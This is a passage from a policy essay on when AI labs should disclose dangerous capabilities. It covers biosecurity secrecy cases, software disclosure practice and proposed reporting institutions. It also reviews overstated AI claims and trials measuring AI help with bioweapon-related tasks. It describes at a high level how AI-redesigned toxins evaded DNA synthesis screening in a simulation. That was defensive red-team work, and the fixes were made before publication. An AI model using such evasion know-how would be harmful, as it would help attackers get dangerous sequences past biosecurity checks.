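The secrecy also hindered defenders. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had asked for the strain in 2011 to test treatments but received it only in January 2014. Andreas Rummel, a German researcher, wanted at least part of the sequence because laboratories could not otherwise recognize patients poisoned by the toxin. Rummel said Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would let anyone make a weapon, and he could not check whether the toxin was new.

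Less than a year after receiving the strain, CDC scientists showed that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile protected against the toxin, as NPR reported in *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). Food and Drug Administration scientists, who knew of the CDC's findings, published the sequence that December. The full study, which CIDRAP reported in June 2015, described the toxin as a hybrid of two known types. Its first author, Susan Maslanka, guessed that the California team had tested an older, weaker antitoxin.

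For 14 months, anyone looking for a weapon could read that an untreatable poison existed, while most of the people able to disprove the claim lacked the material to do so. The delay would have been even worse if the claim had been right, because defenders would have needed the strain to develop a new treatment. Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, approved of keeping the sequence from the public while the danger was unclear. But he objected that vetted laboratories could have received the strain sooner and the sequence in confidence.

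Lewis and colleagues lean toward at least limited disclosure in this case, partly because the worst outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe. They would require a stronger case for disclosing work such as a 2001 experiment in which an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Someone who applied the idea to smallpox, which spreads from person to person, might defeat the vaccine.

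### Designs without products

AI can design toxic molecules far faster than anyone can make them. In 2022 researchers reported that a drug-discovery model had proposed 40,000 in under six hours. As critics usually point out, making a molecule takes ingredients, equipment and skill, which a list of candidates doesn't supply. An attacker who already had all three could use a known poison instead, so the number of designs is a poor measure of harm. The paper's main hazard was probably the idea that a tool for finding medicines could also be used to find poisons.

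Turning a design into a product is easier for proteins, because companies make DNA to order. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* explains that AI can design a protein but not make one. A customer can order the matching gene, but software screens such orders for dangerous sequences. In late 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began testing whether AI could redesign known toxins so that the software missed them. Most of the redesigned versions got through. The experiment was a computer simulation, as Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* explains, so it did not establish that any of the redesigned toxins would work.

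The team then borrowed methods from computer security. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers to fix the screening software. The researchers published in *Science* in October 2025, after the fixes were in wide use. They left the sensitive data and code with IBBIS, a nonprofit that checks who is requesting the material and why, and sorts it into tiers by hazard. The NSABB had wanted this kind of controlled access thirteen years earlier.

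Some of the officials and experts the team consulted wanted full openness so that others could repeat the work, while others urged restraint. According to The Tech (2025), a White House biosecurity official read an early version and advised the researchers not to distribute it, and the paper's first submission failed because it was too vague to reproduce.

Attackers who read the published paper learned of a weakness that many companies had already repaired, which was much less useful than learning of it in 2023 would have been. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) put the repaired software through a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* and found that it held up well. They again kept their data under controlled access. But the repair protects only where companies screen their orders. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening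 and Recordkeeping* asks US lawmakers to require screening.

### The head start, in days

The DNA case went well because defenders finished before the public announcement. Often they cannot, and then the effect of an announcement depends on how much it speeds up attackers compared with defenders.

Suppose that Heron, the invented model from the water-plant example, has found a real way into the software that controls the pumps. The plants need D days to fix the flaw once they learn of it. Attackers would find it on their own after A days, or after B days if the lab announces it, where B is smaller than A. With an announcement, the plants are exposed for D − B days, or not at all if B is at least D. If the lab says nothing and the plants learn of the flaw from the first attack, they are exposed for all D days.

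Suppose D is 90 days and A is 120. A general warning cuts the attackers' time to 60 days, and publishing the working exploit cuts it to 5.

| What the lab does | Attackers ready | Plants repaired | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Day 120 | Day 210 | 90 |
| Publishes the exploit | Day 5 | Day 90 | 85 |
| Publishes a general warning | Day 60 | Day 90 | 30 |
| Tells every plant in private | Day 120 | Day 90 | 0 |

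Private notice is better than a public warning if it reaches every plant and nobody leaks it. If it reaches only a share c of the plants, the rest remain exposed for 90 days after the first attack, and the average exposure across all plants is 90 × (1 − c) days. This is less than the public warning's 30 days only if the lab reaches more than two thirds of the plants. A lab can do that when three companies make all the affected software, but probably not when thousands of small operators each have to act.

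It looks odd that publishing the exploit does slightly better than silence. This happens because the table takes for granted that attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Let p be the chance that they would have, and assume that any announcement makes it certain. Silence then costs p × D days of exposure on average, against D − B for an announcement. Announcing is better when

p > 1 − B/D.

The threshold is 1 − 60/90, or about 33%, for the general warning and 1 − 5/90, or about 94%, for the exploit. A lab that put the chance at 50% should warn the plants but withhold the exploit.

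In April 2026, Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, which amounts to arguing that p was high. That is a good reason to issue a general warning, but it would justify publishing unrepaired exploits only if the company were nearly certain of it.

The formula includes the number of days of exposure but not the number of attackers active on each day. If the warning triples the number of attackers, 30 days of exposure are as bad as the 90 days that follow silence when p is 1. The distinction Lewis and colleagues draw between skilled and unskilled attackers matters most here. A warning adds few attackers if it tells experts what they were about to discover, but it may add many if it leads amateurs to a tool they can use.

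For a virus that nobody can treat, D may last years or never end. The threshold then approaches 100%, and publishing a method is almost never worthwhile. A warning that leaves B close to A does much less damage, and it can still be worthwhile if it starts work on a treatment. But D may be a guess. In the botulinum case, officials feared they had no treatment, but the right one was already in the stockpile.

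### Why attackers' reading habits are hard to observe

The difference between A and B matters most in this calculation and is the hardest number to measure. Among the cases above, only the al-Qaeda message records how an attacker reacted to a warning. It became public because Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, happened to buy two computers in Kabul after the invasion. The seller said they came from Atif's office. Groups that read a warning and gave up, or acted on it without writing down why, leave no comparable record. Al-Zawahiri's account of his own motives may also be wrong. Governments probably hold more captured documents and interrogation records than they have released, and counting how often these refer to public warnings would be more informative than arguing further about one memo. In software, defenders can at least compare attacks before and after a disclosure.

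AI labs could collect evidence that biologists never had, because people who try to misuse a lab's model have to type their requests into it. A lab could count the requests its safeguards block on a dangerous topic in the weeks before and after an announcement, and compare them with requests on an equally dangerous topic that it hasn't mentioned. A rise confined to the announced topic would suggest an attention hazard but not prove one, because journalists, researchers and curious people would be testing the model too. The count would also miss the most careful attackers, who would use a model that runs on their own computers. Still, if several announcements produced no rise, labs would have a weaker excuse for keeping general warnings private.

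## What software vulnerability disclosure offers as a model

Most software companies and the people who find flaws in their products now follow much the same procedure, called coordinated disclosure, and researchers have measured some of its effects on repairs and attacks. AI labs already borrow from it. For example, Anthropic's 135-day promise for certain flaws in other people's software is the usual kind of disclosure deadline. But only part of the procedure fits when a lab is disclosing what its own model can do.

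### From private report to public details

Coordinated disclosure usually has six steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that makes the software.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks that the flaw is real.
3. The vendor writes and tests a fix, sometimes with the finder's help.
4. Until the fix is ready, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps quiet. This period is the embargo.
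5. The vendor releases the fix with an advisory, a public notice that tells users which products have the flaw and what to install.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, often after a further delay so that users can install the fix.

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers the vendor's side of disclosure, such as how to receive reports and publish advisories. It sets no universal deadline, so the organizations that report flaws set their own.

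The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps people who have found a software flaw but cannot get an answer from the vendor. It checks the report, decides whether to take the case and contacts the vendor itself. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC discloses the flaw publicly 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It can move the date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if fixing it requires changing an established standard.

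Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a fix and users another 30 to install it. The rules in Google Project Zero (2019), which the team has updated since, work out like this:

| What happens | When the details become public |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a fix on day 40 | Day 70 |
| The vendor releases a fix on day 85 | Day 115 |
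| The vendor promises a fix within 14 days of the deadline and delivers it on day 100 | Day 120 at the latest |
| Day 90 arrives with no fix in sight | Day 90 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw, and the vendor has no fix after a week | Day 7 |

Google made exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest kept Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, under embargo for 216 days.

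### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that is closer to what an AI lab does when it announces a danger but withholds the details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Google, explained that a fix often stalls between companies. For example, a chip maker may repair its driver, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker ships the repair. With early notice, the phone maker knows to expect a repair from the chip maker.

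Willis denied that the notices would help attackers, calling them "an alert, not a blueprint". But the notices don't give the flaw's severity, so a phone maker that reads one can't tell whether to drop other work.

The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed more than 40 reports within their deadlines and six that had passed them without a fix. Five of the six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the oldest had been open for 231 days. The list is a good public record of which vendors are late. It is less informative about the delay that the trial was supposed to shorten, because only about a fifth of the closed entries give the date when the fix first reached a user's device. It also doesn't record attacks, so it cannot confirm Willis's prediction.

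### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

There is fairly good evidence that vendors work faster under public pressure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus, and estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on each day that a flaw stays secret. Half of such flaws would have a patch after about 69 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, half would have a patch after about 27 days.

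The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted the group's data on how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went without a patch, and the curves did not show the faster repairs that people expect from publicity. The plot and the 2010 estimate could both be right. If finders tend to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors fix the worst flaws faster anyway, then privately reported flaws will be patched quickly because of their severity rather than the secrecy. The 2010 estimate deserves more weight because, unlike the plot, it accounts for severity.

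Google's experience also suggests that deadlines speed up fixes. For more than a decade before Project Zero, its researchers let vendors set the timetable, and many fixes took over six months. Between February 2015 and July 2025, under deadlines, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the 14-day grace period. Only 60, or about 3%, became public without a patch. This comparison has no control group, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports ahead of those without deadlines. Some of the speedup may therefore have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people found.

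*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models how much time a vendor should get to patch a flaw before the flaw is made public. A vendor that sets its own pace patches too slowly, because its customers bear much of the damage from attacks. A shorter deadline makes the vendor hurry, but it exposes customers if the patch still isn't ready. In the model, neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication is the best policy. This reasoning applies only if a deadline can make a vendor work harder on a patch. If nobody can make one, a shorter deadline exposes customers sooner without speeding up a fix.

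### Whether attacks follow

For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched security records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had exploited a flaw before anyone disclosed it. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. So secrecy had kept these flaws from most attackers, though not all. Because the sample contains only flaws that somebody was already exploiting, it can't show what disclosure does to a flaw that no attacker has found.

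In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users. They recorded traffic in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to 328 flaws. In the first period, 38 of the flaws were still secret, 80 were public without a patch and 210 had patches. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. But when a vendor patched an unpublished flaw, attacks jumped before declining, probably because attackers study patches to learn what they repair. Honeypots attract people who attack at random and miss those who pick their victims, so the study provides little evidence about spies or saboteurs.

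*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws published in full with flaws that went through limited disclosure. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. According to a course summary from Temple University, full disclosure did not change the total volume of attacks, because the attacks also died out sooner. Timing still matters, because more computers are unrepaired in the first week than in the tenth. This is a good argument for Project Zero's practice of waiting for a fix, then giving users a month to install it before publishing the details.

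These studies all predate AI models that can write exploits, which could change the findings a lot. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because turning a report into a working attack takes a lot of further research, and anyone capable of that could find flaws of their own. This argument is weaker if a model can do the research cheaply, and Claude Mythos Preview was already turning flaws into exploits in April 2026. The 30 days users get to install a fix also protect them less if a model can work out the flaw from the patch in an afternoon. Software disclosure deadlines may therefore need revising before anyone adapts them for announcing AI capabilities.

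### Where a dangerous ability differs

In software, a fix ends both the danger and the need for secrecy. A lab can put safeguards on its own model, but they don't protect against a rival's model or a stolen copy, so there is no date after which the details are safe to publish. A lab that copied the software procedure literally could do harm. Project Zero publishes flaws that a vendor declines to fix, reasoning that a problem the vendor won't treat as a security flaw needs no secrecy. A lab following the same rule would publish a method for making an untreatable virus because nobody could do anything about it.

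Some AI abilities have something like a patch. AI's ability to get toxins past DNA screening had one, because a manageable number of companies could update their software. Vulnerability disclosure fits best as a model when an ability exploits a weakness that identifiable people can repair.

More often, no single organization is responsible for the repair. An ability to attack industrial equipment affects water plants, hospitals, equipment makers and several governments. Software disclosure works badly in such cases too. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organizations, and asks vendors not to share them unnecessarily, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who is included. A lab can't follow that practice when thousands of organizations have to prepare, but it should expect the same problems. There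 were disputes, for example, over who got early access to Mythos Preview.

Project Zero sets a disclosure deadline partly because attackers regularly find the same flaws as its researchers. Other labs may likewise develop the same AI capability, but while a patch protects users no matter who finds the flaw next, one lab's safeguards don't affect another lab's model. A lab should therefore set its deadline by counting back from the date it expects others to catch up. If it expects that in six months, a 90-day embargo leaves the public about three months to prepare, and a one-year embargo leaves none.

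The difference in incentives seems to me the most serious, because deadlines work by embarrassment.

*Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) found that a software company's shares lost about 0.6% on average when a flaw in its product became public. An outsider who finds a flaw can threaten the vendor with that loss by setting a deadline for publication. An AI lab, by contrast, finds a dangerous capability in a model it makes and sells itself, and news of the capability may raise the lab's value. No outsider sets it a deadline, so the lab can announce early to impress customers or late to avoid regulators, and a policy it wrote for itself could allow either.

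Google has a similar conflict when Project Zero examines Android. Project Zero handles this by reporting flaws in Google's products under the same rules as everyone else's, which is why those five overdue flaws are on a public list. A lab's testing team could publish its dates the same way, although the lab would still pay the team's salaries.

### What carries over

Named recipients, deadlines and a public notice that the lab is withholding something would all work without a patch.

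Nobody can check a lab's claim that it has informed "the relevant authorities" unless the lab names the agency and the date. A reporter can then ask the agency whether the report arrived.

When a dangerous ability has no fix, a lab can use a disclosure deadline to schedule its next statement, but not to publish the method. In that statement, the lab would have to report whether its claim still stands, has grown or has shrunk, and what it is still withholding. The date for any correction would then be set before anyone knows whether one is needed.

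Suppose that on March 1 the lab that makes Heron, the invented model, tells three makers of pump software and the national cybersecurity agency what it found. On March 8 it publishes a notice saying that it has reported a cybersecurity ability to the agency, is withholding the method, and will make a further statement by May 30. The notice doesn't mention pumps. Project Zero can safely name a product because everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. But if few people expected AI to manage a certain step in making a weapon, the news that it can is itself a hazard, and a notice about that ability has to be vaguer.

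Most published software flaws also get a number in a shared public catalogue called CVE, and CERT/CC creates or passes on a CVE record as part of its process. When someone revises a record, anyone who looks up its number finds the revision. Labs make their claims in blog posts, system cards and interviews, with no common number to connect the first version of a claim to the latest.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous abilities

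O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted the procedure to AI after interviewing 66 experts. "Dual-use" here means that an ability poses a serious risk but may also help defenders. The proposal is for the United States, and it divides the work among three groups:

- **Finders** report the ability. They include the lab, evaluators it hires, independent researchers and government testers. Employees could report as whistleblowers if the lab kept quiet.
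- **A coordinator**, preferably a government office, receives the reports, judges their urgency and passes them on. The proposal considers homes for it in the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy.
- **Defenders** act on the reports, in working groups that each have a lead agency. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead on biological weapons, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on hacking, and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear weapons. The coordinator would handle models that act autonomously, since no existing agency clearly covers them.

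O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to process between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. Each report would include test results, safeguards, response plans and the computing power used for the model. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which thieves could use to build a competing system. The president and the National Security Council would hear about threats that might kill hundreds of people.

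In one of their scenarios, a lab discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The lab tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result and escalates it, and the lab tightens its security. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them repaired. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves little.

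In their biological scenario, academic researchers find that a design tool produces workable viruses more often than earlier versions did, and others could have a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. A government laboratory tests the finding. DNA companies improve their screening, and the agencies may ask the developer to restrict access. These steps don't fully resolve the problem, so the working group keeps monitoring the tool as it improves.

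When a lab doesn't know whom to warn because the problem has no clear owner, it can report to the coordinator. Hired evaluators and employees can also report there if the lab would rather say nothing. The coordinator's small staff could plausibly keep up only if it handles reports about AI abilities and leaves individual software flaws to existing channels. Mythos Preview would have led to one report about its abilities and thousands about individual flaws.

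The public gets much less from the proposal. It aims to give defenders as much time as possible before information about the ability becomes public, but it sets no date for publication, so a report could stay secret indefinitely. It also doesn't guarantee that rival labs will be included. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending findings about dangerous abilities to governments, independent experts and those developers that contribute findings of their own. This rewards participation, but a lab that refuses to take part gets no warning, even if its model has the same ability and weaker safeguards.

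The larger gap is in corrections. O'Brien and colleagues want penalties for inaccurate reports and ways to verify them, but they include no procedure for amending a report or reaching everyone who received the first version. Without such a procedure, penalties could give a lab that discovers its own mistake a reason to hide it. Exempting labs from penalties when they promptly correct themselves would help. So would a log of recipients, since a working group may have passed the original warning to dozens of companies. The log matters just as much when later tests make a finding urgent, because an agency that filed it as one to watch needs to know.

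### Three tiers for biology tests

A reporting office leaves the question of what each audience sees mostly open. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers address that question for tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm.

| Audience | What it may see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, a sample question with hazardous parts removed, main results and limitations |
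| Trusted agencies, researchers and developers | Complete attack scenarios, detailed methods, interpretation of the results, and how testers enhanced the model |
| The few who must act, such as the developer | Specific ways to exploit the model, training data and private test sets |

Many entries can move to a more restricted tier if the results are alarming. For instance, a lab would normally name the model it tested, but not if the test exposed an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase the risk. The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether to publish enhancements, such as extra tools or training that improve a model's performance. Many wanted them public, because a poor score means little if the testers barely tried. The Forum keeps the details in the middle tier but suggests that a lab could publish how many hours its testers spent.

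One rule in the tiers resembles a disclosure deadline for software vulnerabilities. Details of how to exploit a model can go to more people once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set time such as 12 months.

Some of the experts wanted labs to be more open when they claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. They reasoned that the details are less hazardous if the model lacks the ability, and that outsiders need them to check a claim on which safety depends. If a lab says Heron cannot help with a virus, other scientists should be able to see whether the questions made it too easy for Heron to fail or the testers gave up too soon.

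The reasoning assumes that the claim of inability is right. Suppose outsiders read the detailed report, try a better method and find that Heron can help after all. Openness has then led to an upward correction, as intended, but the published tasks and methods now describe a real danger, and the lab can't take them back. A lab can reduce this risk by removing hazardous specifics even from reassuring reports, and it should decide what to remove before it sees the results. Otherwise, attackers can infer from a missing subfield or sample task where the alarming result was.

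The Forum's guidelines have no procedure for handling changed claims. When a lab withdraws a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, readers may have only a brief new risk rating to correct a long, detailed report. When a lab lowers its estimate of a danger, details it once withheld may become safe to publish, but nothing in the guidelines prompts the lab to review them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls for tiered disclosure and for institutions that can keep risk models up to date. A modest first step would be for the Forum to add to its public tier the date of the latest review and a link from each old result to the one that replaced it.

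## Past claims that shrank, held or grew

Several well-known claims about AI shrank after outsiders examined them, one within days. But estimates of how much AI helps people with dangerous biology have mostly risen.

### GPT-2 and the abuse that did not appear

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fluent prose, but released only the smallest of its four versions. VentureBeat quotes the company's reason as "concerns about the larger models being misused". OpenAI released the second size in May, the third in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks of one size before releasing the next.

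GPT-2's writing did prove convincing in research at Cornell University, where 72% of one group of readers found its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that a person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% applies to GPT-2's better output.

OpenAI had feared that people would abuse GPT-2, but in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while admitting that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that abuse was possible by training versions of the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

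Withholding the full GPT-2 model kept it from others only briefly. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a full-size replica, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

The nine months are a poor test of how dangerous the full model was, because for most of that time the public couldn't get it. OpenAI still saw no wave of abuse after the Brown replica came out, which makes the test a little better. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released a similar model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them.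 That is a decent argument for releasing a model in stages, but a lab can practise doing so without alarming anyone.

### The ransomware figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) described 80% of ransomware attacks as "AI-driven" in its full title. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

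The paper's evidence was a table of eight criminal groups classed as "AI-enabled". The table included every attack by each group, from 815 by LockBit down to 74 by FunkSec. The totals add up to 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks recorded for 2023 and 2024, which gives the 80% figure. So if one member of LockBit had once used a chatbot to edit an email, all 815 of the group's attacks would count toward the 80%. For Akira, which had 314 attacks, the table's footnote cites a web page whose title is a prediction about AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covers.

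The claim grew as it was repeated. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to AI-enabled groups, but its summary says AI "drives" them. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then called the paper "almost complete nonsense". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, said there was no evidence that nearly all of them used AI. He also pointed out that the paper called the Emotet malware AI-driven, although it had been gone for years. MIT Sloan took the paper down and promised an update. According to Techzine, it also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

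Michael Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. The call to find a measure is hard to reconcile with the paper, which had already given a figure of 80.83%. His more modest claim that AI use is rising may well be right, but a count of attacks by labeled groups can't support it.

The figure lasted at least five months. Readers could refute it using the table in the paper, without secret data or access to a model.

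### The Erdős posts

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, keeps a website that lists which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote in a post that the company's GPT-5 model had "found" answers to ten "previously unsolved" problems from the list and had got part of the way on 11 others. Most readers would take this to mean that GPT-5 had written new proofs.

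Bloom called the post "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The post was therefore literally accurate in saying "found", but wrong to call the problems "previously unsolved". According to Scientific American, the search began when a mathematician named Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems while checking the literature, and it pointed him to a reference. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to look for lost solutions to others.

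OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts within days, The Decoder reports. Nobody could have used the claim to hurt anyone, and Bloom could check it more easily than almost anyone else.

The reaction went too far as well. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". But AI soon began solving Erdős problems that nobody had solved. The mathematician Terence Tao called one of these solutions "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. In spring 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved another after an amateur, Liam Price, gave it only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the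 future of mathematics* (2026). AI has since solved many open problems outright. Anyone who concluded from the collapse of Weil's claim that AI could not do new mathematics was wrong within months. His post was still an overclaim, because in October 2025 he had no evidence for what it implied.

### Two biology trials from 2024

Bloom could answer OpenAI almost at once because he knew his own website. Finding out whether AI helps people make biological weapons takes longer, because researchers have to recruit participants, give them a safe stand-in for the real task and compare them with people who don't have the model. The result may be out of date by the time they publish it.

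OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports one of the early trials, which recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use the internet and GPT-4, and the other half only the internet. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was not statistically significant.

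That conclusion depended on how OpenAI tested for significance. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Someone who runs 20 tests should therefore expect about one such result even if there are no real effects. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests the threshold for each is 0.25%. OpenAI had compared several measures for each task and group, and it applied the correction. It conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

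Marcus accused OpenAI of underreporting a danger, though two years later he would accuse Anthropic of hype. He argued that the statistical correction is meant for researchers who search many possible effects for a significant one, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, identifies this as the critics' core objection.

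Marcus was right about that, but some of his other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that GPT-4 helped the biologists on all five tasks, and that five coins all land tails only once in 32 throws. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to lead on every one. He also noted that four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 got a high score on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, its group would get at least four of the five high scores about 17% of the time.

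Significance tests limit false alarms, but when the subject is a weapon, missing a real danger may be much worse, as OpenAI acknowledged. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore advise researchers to publish results both with and without the correction for multiple comparisons. They also advise basing any claim of safety on an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. OpenAI's trial could not easily have passed such a test, because with 25 people in each condition it could detect only very large effects.

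RAND, a research organization, had published a null result a few days earlier. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the trial, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with language models from the summer of 2023 and some without. The difference in how workable the plans were had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. With so few teams, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

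A forum post on bioterrorism, titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, soon described both trials as finding "no effect". The trials had found no significant effect, which doesn't show that there was none, so the reassuring claim went beyond the evidence.

### Whether "cannot rule out" can be deflated

In 2025 Anthropic and then OpenAI turned on stronger protections for models that they could not show to be safe. Anthropic also had some evidence of danger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials with novices had found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, and that this contributed to the decision to turn on the protections for Claude Opus 4. They also criticize earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

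"We cannot rule out that the model helps" is a statement about what the lab knows. If a later trial finds that the model doesn't help, the statement was still true when the lab made it. Critics can refute it only by showing that the lab already had the evidence to rule the danger out. A later trial can make the statement obsolete, but only if the lab has said how much help would be too much.

Labs have been slow to say which test results would count as dangerous. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew what increase in access to information would be dangerous. In November 2026 it published a test of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself in a simulation. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's admission that "we do not yet have an indicative threshold" for what would be concerning. A lab with no threshold can keep saying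 "cannot rule out" indefinitely, or stop whenever that suits it, and outsiders have no standard for objecting to either.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that came closest to ruling something out. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of the usual safeguards, while the rest had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

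Too few people finished for the trial to show that AI was useless. People with AI got further in most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

Suppose a lab had said in advance that it would drop its warning once a trial excluded a fivefold uplift, a figure Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example. This trial would have met that standard for these tasks and models, since 2.62 is well below 5. If the lab had chosen a twofold uplift instead, the warning would have stayed. The same data can lead to different decisions depending on the threshold, which is a good reason to choose it before the trial.

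### Estimates that rose

Models from the same period appeared far more helpful on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours to solve biology problems that involved no laboratory work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered. Better models can't explain the difference from the laboratory trial, because both trials used the leading models of mid-2025. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

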